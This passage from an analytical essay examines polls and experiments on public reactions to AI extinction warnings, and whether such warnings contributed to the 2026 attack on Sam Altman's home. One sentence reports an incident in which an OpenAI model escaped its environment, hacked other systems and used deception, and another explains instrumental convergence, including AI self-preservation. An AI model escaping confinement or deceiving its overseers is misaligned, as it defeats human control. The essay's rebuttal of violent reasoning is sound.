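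Voters may also see no way to act on their fear. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll, published by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in October 2026, in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Someone who is terrified of AI but thinks neither party would handle it better has no reason to base their vote on it. A few people who answer "likely" probably mean only that they dislike AI, though these polls can't show how many.

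### Have the warnings changed minds?

The Politico poll took place days after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. About half of those surveyed thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. This is fairly good evidence that the public takes the warnings to be sincere. In a Quinnipiac poll, however, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are compatible, since people often believe a company they distrust when it admits to a danger.

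It is harder to show that the warnings caused the belief. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI is rare, and that most pollsters change the question each time. YouGov, a partial exception, found in 2023 that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By about September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

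Conservatives' views on AI extinction did not change over three years of hearing warnings. President Trump had dismissed the fears, which may have reassured his supporters, while liberals may have come to distrust AI companies for reasons unrelated to the warnings. AI also improved greatly over the same period. Any of these could matter more than the warnings, but the conservative figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings frighten everyone who hears them.

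In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was up 11 points in a year. When Quinnipiac asked again in late September, after the loudest warnings so far, the figure was 53%. Attitudes to AI had worsened before the executives spoke, and by this measure they got no worse afterwards.

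### What people dislike about AI

When pollsters ask what is wrong with AI, people most often mention work and privacy. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters said that AI hurts privacy and 56% that it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In Blue Rose's March survey, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers who lose their jobs to AI. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

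But most of these results cannot show that extinction matters less to people, because the pollsters did not offer it as an answer. Every specific worry on Blue Rose's March list was about employment. In a YouGov survey about technology in general that did include extinction, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

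*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the same order. It used a survey of 1,099 American adults run in the summer of 2023 by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 3.86 to the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction, slightly below the neutral point, and 5.07 to the statement that it may harm future generations. However, "likely" is a much stronger word than "may", so some of that gap would probably disappear if both statements used the same word.

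Polls find more concern about losing control of AI than about extinction. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves, which is a large share for a danger once found only in films. Still, the polls suggest that AI would be unpopular even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

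Survey results in Britain look similar. In April, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over and found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it positive for humanity. The survey did not establish what the 41% feared.

### Whether belief lowers support for AI research

People who see more danger in AI want more restrictions on it. Bullock and colleagues combined the extinction statement with three others about harm into a single measure of perceived risk. Among people of similar age, politics and trust in institutions, someone one standard deviation higher on this measure was about half a standard deviation higher in support for slowing AI down and nearly 0.6 higher in support for banning the most advanced kinds, which are large effects for a survey.

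They are also only correlations. Fear may lead people to want a ban, or people who already dislike AI may agree with any negative claim about it. Because the measure combines extinction with personal and national harm, it can't isolate what belief in extinction contributes.

Many people who see a danger in AI do not want to stop its development. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% wanted to pause development, so at least 15% of all adults saw the risk but did not choose a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific advances. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards even if they slow development.

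Whether this counts as harm to AI research depends on what the critic is defending. A company that wants to build superintelligence quickly and without rules plainly lacks public support, and may never have had it. But these surveys covered speed, bans and safety rules, not cuts to government spending on AI research, which researchers who remembered the AI winter feared. They also sampled only the public, while the second premise is about funders and lawmakers as well.

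### Human enhancement

Goertzel and More worried about transhumanism as well as AI, but pollsters have asked about it much less. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults about human enhancement in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. It found that 56% thought widespread use of brain implants to process information faster would be bad for society, and 13% thought it would be good. On editing a baby's genes to prevent serious disease, 30% thought widespread use would be good, 30% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. In 2013, Pew found that 56% of Americans would not want treatments that let them live to 120 or beyond, while 38% would.

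Most Americans were therefore unenthusiastic about two central transhumanist hopes before extinction warnings became front-page news. This supports the impression, from the movement's own quarrels, that transhumanism has an image problem largely unrelated to AI. The public also cares little about the well-being of artificial minds, another of the movement's concerns. When Clearer Thinking asked people to rate 16 worries about AI, the possible suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin.

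None of these surveys measured whether fear of AI lowers people's opinion of transhumanism. Asking the same people about both would help, but the answers would be hard to interpret. A person who distrusts all new technology will probably fear AI and dislike brain implants without either attitude causing the other, while someone like Yudkowsky fears AI and favours making humans more intelligent. Researchers could test the effect better by showing extinction warnings to a randomly chosen group, then asking everyone in the study about life-extension drugs, gene editing and brain implants. They should ask about the word "transhumanism" separately, because the warnings could damage the movement's reputation without putting anyone off a drug that slows ageing.

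## What experiments show about extinction messages

Several research teams have shown people warnings of extinction from AI and measured the effects. None has published results on life-extension drugs, brain implants or public money for AI research, so their experiments can't settle whether the warnings harm transhumanism or AI research. The experiments do show how much a single warning affects people and which kinds of message make people want to act.

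A message persuades people if it changes what they believe. It mobilises them if they do something as a result, such as sign a petition. It does reputational damage if they come to think worse of the field it describes or the person who delivered it. Each effect can occur without the others. A listener might accept that AI could kill everyone and do nothing, or reject the idea and decide the speaker is a crank. Critics of extinction warnings mostly fear mobilisation and reputational damage, but researchers have mostly measured persuasion.

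### Extinction headlines and present harms

The largest experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three of them online between February and June 2024 and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans, and nobody took part in more than one.

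One group saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, along with the articles' opening lines. Other groups saw headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing quality would not differ between topics. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

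The extinction headlines had a modest effect. They raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31. That rise could have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three experiments.

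People who read about extinction did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The best evidence that extinction messages distract from present harms came from the second experiment, in which readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be noise. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

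This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about politics. Someone filling in a rating scale can give both extinction and biased algorithms the highest score, but legislatures have limited time and funders have limited money. A committee could spend a whole year on superintelligence and neglect biased algorithms, even if voters remained equally worried about both. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

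### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University spent an hour on the argument that AI threatens human extinction, compared with the minute or two it takes to read five headlines. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

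*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous poll of the audience before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

Eighty-nine people answered both times. Fifty-four gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median, which is the middle person's answer, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the middle of each range. That rise makes the event sound more persuasive than it was, because the median could only move by a whole range at a time, so a few people crossing a boundary could shift it by 20 points.

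The people who knew least beforehand moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

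The fall among experts came from two people, so it is very weak evidence that knowing more makes anyone less afraid. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting what people want. Most of the experts may also have already known the arguments, which would explain why eight of the ten did not change their answer.

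The audience was far from typical, since people who thought the idea ridiculous had little reason to attend. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The audience's average estimate of the risk before the talk was also about three times the average that AI researchers gave when asked a similar question in 2023. A less sympathetic audience would have had more room to change its views, but might have been more reluctant to do so.

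The event also had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from politeness towards the speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the remaining 89 would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. Soares also helped measure the success of his own talk, though he and Kestin list most of these limitations.

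### Essays with a placebo

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an older experiment that did have a control group. In 2016, Scott Alexander asked roughly 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four of the essays argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

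Concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo, with no clear difference among the four essays. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. Readers who began with only a little knowledge of the subject moved by 0.8 points, but this was not clearly different from the change among other readers, so it only slightly supports the pattern at Harvard.

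The participants were fans of a blogger who worried about AI, and about a third of them did not return for the second survey. One of them pointed out in the comments that people could usually tell whether their essay was meant to persuade them and may have answered accordingly. Alexander replied that some readers of the placebo essay had seemed puzzled about what it had to do with AI.

The experiments found effects of fairly similar size. The headlines shifted people's answers by 3 to 7% of the length of the scale, and the essays and the Harvard event shifted them by about 6%. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, but none of the results suggests that a single warning makes an untroubled person frightened. People who hear warnings for years might move further or might get used to them, but none of these experiments repeated the message, so they can't show which.

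### Warnings that AI experts read

It matters whether extinction warnings persuade people who work in AI, because funders and lawmakers often take advice from them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, and roughly one in ten did AI safety research.

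Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three were an extract from Stuart Russell, an extract from the 2000 essay by Bill Joy that had so annoyed Max More, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used as a baseline, was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

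Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, an average of about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Alexander found. The result shows only that a five-minute reading doesn't transform experts' opinions, not that experts can't be persuaded.

Field thinks some experts are sceptical because they have never come across the arguments. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was modest, and the reason might be that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about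 such ideas.

The "experts" at Harvard were people who said they knew the arguments about extinction very well, whereas most of Field's participants knew a lot about machine learning and much less about those arguments. Many of Field's participants would have counted as newcomers at Harvard, yet their views hardly changed, while the Harvard newcomers' views did. Perhaps an hour's discussion persuades people better than a short extract, or perhaps people who choose to attend a talk are easier to persuade than people who answer an email. It may also be harder to frighten someone who builds AI systems for a living. If so, expert advisers might protect research budgets from public alarm, whether or not the alarm is justified.

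### Which messages make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would get Americans to act. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with AI's risks. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. All four consider extinction a real danger and want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. They also argue at length, from psychology, that talking about extinction is a poor way to create that demand, so they had expectations about the test's results.

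A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the strongest and weakest reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a local representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score, as they can on an ordinary rating scale.

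Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent because all three did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

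The ranking is probably right, but it does not show that extinction messages put people off, because even the lowest-ranked message could have made people more willing to act. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that saw no message, so they can't tell whether the extinction messages increased people's willingness to act, reduced it, or had no effect. They nevertheless conclude that trying to build a movement around catastrophic risk might be "even counterproductive", which is more than their test can support.

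The experiments also measured what people said would move them, without asking them to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw politics as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. So even jobs, the highest-scoring theme, may produce fewer petitions and phone calls than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly exponential growth proceeds, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They accept that nobody has shown directly that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. They also raise a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which made many Americans think harder about nuclear war. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many could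 remember the Second World War. This is plausible, but it supports the third reason more than the first, because people watching a film about nuclear war were also thinking about death.

Critics such as ITIF fear that frightened voters will demand strict laws. These results give them less reason to worry about extinction warnings, but more reason to worry about other messages about AI. An industry lobbyist who wanted to avoid regulation might even prefer campaigners to talk about extinction, since messages about jobs and children seem more likely to prompt people to write to politicians.

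Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with those subjects for that reason. They hope that laws passed to protect children, such as those requiring safety tests and independent audits, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only parental controls. Soares, who advises against starting with lesser problems, would presumably expect that result.

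### From jobs to rogue AI

Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about everyday harms and warning about extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen, so researchers can see which lines they respond to.

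The script that worked with all four groups began with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then described an emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed environment, hacked others and used deception. Future problems came next, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or AI threatening humanity by itself. The script ended with specific measures, including government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

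In the first round, in July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

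It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the incident, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't describe any group that heard about future dangers first, so the order of the topics may not matter. It also doesn't give the number of participants, their scores or who paid for the work. Focus groups are good for finding out why people react as they do, but they are too small to show how many voters would react the same way.

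In one study from July, participants supported all six of the AI policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, people want restrictions on AI for reasons other than fear of catastrophe, and extinction warnings deserve less of the blame for turning people against it. The policies were also fairly mild from a researcher's point of view. They included incident reporting, stronger controls on chip exports and more say for residents over data centres, but no cut in research spending.

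### Older advice about science fiction and vivid disasters

Before most of these studies, people who wanted to warn the public had to rely on general principles. Yampolskiy lists six from a 2016 survey of communication strategies by Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They advised speakers to avoid very vivid disasters and most science fiction, let the audience think the problem through, mention credible people who are worried, compare AI with earlier technologies such as nuclear energy, and avoid talking only in abstractions.

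The August script broke the rule about science fiction. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "Hollywood", and participants responded by naming *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script still did better than the one in July. Engagious thinks the references gave people a familiar reference point. But the script also described a real incident, and a comparison with a film is much less risky when the speaker can add that part of it has just happened, which nobody could do in 2016.

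The rule was meant more to protect the field's credibility than to make warnings persuasive. A talk could make an audience more afraid of AI and also less respectful of the people who study it. Engagious reports that people found the August script more plausible, but does not report whether their opinion of AI safety researchers changed.

The evidence on vividness is mixed. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story made people more concerned, but stories about an identifiable victim had a larger effect than stories that relied on statistics. Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which appeared to explain the difference.

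Yet one of the worst messages in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues was a personal story, about someone whose AI therapist had left them unsure what was real. Among Field's experts, Russell's sober extract was received better than the alternatives, including Aschenbrenner's dramatic one. A vivid story about a single victim may affect readers differently from a vivid description of the end of the world. A writer who wants readers to care about extinction would probably do well to follow one of its eight billion victims.

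The advice to mention credible people, such as Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Bill Gates, now needs a qualification. The conservatives in July were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei, so a famous name helps only if the audience trusts the person.

### What nobody has measured

The five recent studies with the most to say about extinction messages measured different things:

| Study | Belief | Action | Opinion of AI research or of the messenger |
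|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Ratings of AI's risks and benefits | Signing a petition, with no result in the main article | Feelings towards AI, with no result in the main article |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Which message people said would make them act | Not measured |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script | Support for six policies, but no action | Whether executives' warnings were convincing |
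| Kestin and Soares | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Not measured, apart from whether the risk should be a priority | Not measured |
| Field | Agreement with nine statements | Not measured | Whether the text was convincing, and whether safety work wastes time |

None of the experiments reports whether a warning changed anyone's support for funding AI research or opinion of transhumanism, though a few have results on closely related questions.

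Before reading anything, only 17% of Field's experts agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. So most of them did not regard people who study the danger as a nuisance, although those who did may have been less likely to answer the email. After the reading, one participant complained that the text extrapolated from past trends as Ray Kurzweil's books do, and dismissed the reasoning with a swear word. The likeness to a famous transhumanist made the warning less credible to this reader, which is the reverse of the harm that Goertzel and More complain about. This is only one comment, but it comes from the sort of technical reader whose respect both sides want.

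Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI progress. Participants did not believe many of its claims, including the promise of exponentially improving health and longevity. This is bad news for transhumanists who hope to win support for AI by promising longer lives. But people who doubt that AI will deliver longer lives may still want them. Engagious also does not compare these participants with others who had heard no warning, so the test does not show whether warnings caused the disbelief.

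Hoes and Gilardi's public data may already contain the most useful evidence. In their second experiment, they asked people about AI policies, as well as about the petition and their feelings. Another researcher could use the data to check whether five headlines about extinction made people like AI less, or made them more willing to sign. The data don't cover research budgets or transhumanism, so somebody would still have to ask about those.

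## Whether extinction warnings lead to violence against AI developers

Even if a warning led only one listener in ten million to violence, that would matter, but an experiment on a few thousand people would almost certainly miss the effect. In April 2026, according to prosecutors, a man who had written about extinction from AI tried to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. People on all sides of the AI debate then argued about who was to blame.

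### The firebombing and the shots

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Prosecutors say the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later, tried to break in, and told the guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

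The evidence about his motive comes mostly from his own writing. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) describes a document that police found on him, in which he opposed AI, called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and admitted to an attempt on Altman's life. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the document also discussed "our impending extinction". The federal prosecutor said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

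According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Cites Mental Crisis in Altman Case* (2026), the district attorney believes the defendant tried to kill Altman because of Altman's work on AI. The public defender says the defendant was in an acute mental health crisis and that the case is "a property crime at best". The defence also says that he had previously advocated peaceful measures, according to Newsday (2026).

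Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. The federal explosives and unregistered firearm charges carry up to 20 and 10 years in prison, respectively. In June, police were trying to find out whether anyone had helped him (Maxwell 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

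ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) covers a state court hearing on 8 July. The defendant's lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. He has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of a trial, but the defence was not seeking it for the moment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Both prosecutions were still pending in July, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

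In a separate incident two days later, just before 3 a.m. on 12 April, police went to Altman's neighbourhood after a report of possible gunfire from a passing car. They arrested a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun recklessly, whether or not at a target. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) gives no motive, does not mention Altman, and describes the investigation as open.

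OpenAI said there was no sign that anyone had aimed at Altman's home (*Two arrested in possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*, 2026), and it told investigators much the same (Hoodline, 2026). *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels to the Industrial Revolution* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted two attacks in three days but acknowledged that it was unclear whether the two suspects in the second had targeted him. Nobody has connected the second incident to AI, so there is no basis for citing both as results of extinction warnings.

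### From extreme stakes to extreme acts

Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that other supporters of the industry also blamed AI's critics for creating a climate of fear.

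Extinction warnings could make violence seem justified. If someone believed that AI would probably kill all eight billion people alive, they could calculate that an act of violence that lowered the chance of that by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Someone who counted only lives would think the act justified. Some of Goertzel's hostile commenters already saw him as a potential mass killer in 2010.

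The calculation is a bad one, even for someone who accepts the warning. A company that loses its chief executive appoints another, and its rivals carry on. An attack also makes it easier to dismiss everyone who shares the attacker's fears, including those trying to negotiate a treaty. If that raised the risk of extinction by one in a million, the attack would cause 8,000 deaths on average by the same arithmetic. A person acting alone cannot know whether an attack would reduce the risk more than it increased it, and anyone convinced that the world depends on his committing a murder has excellent reasons to distrust his own judgement. Most people also think that murder is wrong even when it seems likely to save more lives than it takes.

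Someone who thinks that delaying superintelligence would cause millions of deaths could also use this calculation to justify attacking the people who ask for a delay. More and Bostrom don't draw that conclusion, and it would be absurd to hold them responsible for anyone who did.

But people can still act on a bad argument. The charge of encouraging violence is most plausible against warnings that leave the listener with no peaceful option, or that treat individual researchers as murderers. Yudkowsky's remarks about bombing data centres are harder to judge. He meant governments enforcing a treaty, but an angry or unwell reader might remember only the bombing.

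### Altman's appeal for calmer language

In a blog post published within hours of the attack, Altman initially connected it with a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*, which he called "incendiary", rather than blaming people who warn of extinction. He later withdrew the word, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026). The profile could have affected when Moreno-Gama acted, but it can't have been the source of his fears, because it had appeared only days earlier and he had apparently been writing about extinction since at least January.

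In the same post, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without saying whose she meant.

A week after the attack, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their own language. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) gives examples of that language, including a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Lehane's advice was fairer than Krishnan's, since some of the most frightening statements about AI have come from the people selling it. OpenAI would also benefit from a calmer public, whether or not people had reason to worry.

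### How safety campaigners answered

Campaigners condemned the attack immediately. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public forum on the chat service Discord about two years before the firebombing. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. The Decoder at first described him as a likely follower of the group, and PauseAI replied that he had posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but in December he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. PauseAI banned him after the firebombing.

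PauseAI added that people with legitimate fears need peaceful ways to act on them, because otherwise more of them may act alone. This is plausible, but the accused man's case is poor evidence for it. He had found a peaceful group and, if the prosecutors are right, turned to violence anyway. The case doesn't refute PauseAI either, since nobody can count the people such groups have kept from violence.

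Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. He concluded that preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

Covarrubias was separating two questions that Krishnan had treated as one: whether a warning contributed to an attack, and whether the speaker is to blame. If a newspaper correctly reports that a factory is poisoning a river, and a reader then shoots the factory's owner, the report helped cause the shooting, but few people would conclude that the newspaper should not have published it. They might well blame the newspaper if it had exaggerated the poisoning or printed the owner's address.

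### Did the warnings cause the attack?

If the account in the federal complaint is accurate, fear of extinction was part of the motive for the firebombing. In an essay posted under Moreno-Gama's name, which The Decoder quotes, the writer compared building AI to inviting conquest by a more advanced civilisation and praised warriors willing to kill for their ideas. In April the FBI said it still had work to do on this online material.

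The defence's account does not rule this out, because psychosis can make a person act on a fear it did not cause. Emily Corner and Paul Gill, in *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), found that mental illness was much more common among terrorists who acted alone than among members of terrorist groups, and they rejected the idea that an attacker must be either ill or politically motivated. Nobody can say whether this man, in the same state of mind but without the warnings, would have attacked someone else, harmed himself or done nothing.

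Researchers on radicalisation generally treat extreme beliefs as a poor guide to who will become violent. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), by the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, separates radical opinions from radical actions, because most people with extreme opinions never do anything violent and some violent people have no strong opinions. Belief in extinction from AI fits the first of these patterns. More than 40 million registered voters think extinction is likely, going by The Argument's poll, and almost none of them have attacked anybody.

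Still, the small proportion doesn't show that the warnings are harmless, since one attacker is enough to do harm. A single case can show that an attack is possible, but not how often attacks happen or what would have happened without the warnings. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* is suitably cautious about the recent incidents. It concludes that anger at technology can become "personal, targeted, and violent", but finds no proof of a unified movement or that everyone who dislikes AI is dangerous.

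### Other reasons for anger

Most of the other threats and attacks reported in 2026 had little to do with extinction. A few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre in his district. The councillor said he found a note reading "No data centers". Researchers at Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative found that local officials had faced threats or harassment over AI policy or data centres at least six times in a year.

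AI companies have received threats for various reasons. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees as "punishment" for a theft he accused the company of. Five days after the firebombing, another man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. In December, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had threatened, in a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, to blow up the company's headquarters. He apparently made the threat as a joke after Claude's answers annoyed him, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

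These are only the incidents that reached the news, so they can't show what share of the violence each grievance causes. But they do show that attacks and threats would continue even if everybody stopped talking about extinction.

In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), the extremism scholars Mauro Lubrano and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argue that companies contribute to extremism when they describe AI as both disruptive and inevitable, because this makes people desperate. They also warn against treating opposition to AI as extremism. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, bases its theory of AI-related violence largely on AI's effects on jobs and institutions. The theory draws on conditions that have led to political violence in the past, and the article does not measure how many people AI has made violent.

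The theory about inevitability fits the essay attributed to Moreno-Gama fairly well. Its writer complained that a few men at the top had already made the choice for everyone, and asked whether people should lie back and let it happen. He seems to have combined the campaigners' belief that AI will kill everyone with the promoters' belief that nobody can stop it. If that combination makes people desperate, campaigners can help by explaining what could still prevent the disaster, and companies by not describing their plans as inevitable.

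### Who the attacks harm

AI developers suffer the most direct harm, since they and their families could be killed. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ellis and colleagues report that executives are reconsidering both their security and how they talk about their products. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* reports that SpaceX paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in a year, double the amount two years earlier. The increase is weak evidence about AI, because Musk has made enemies for many other reasons.

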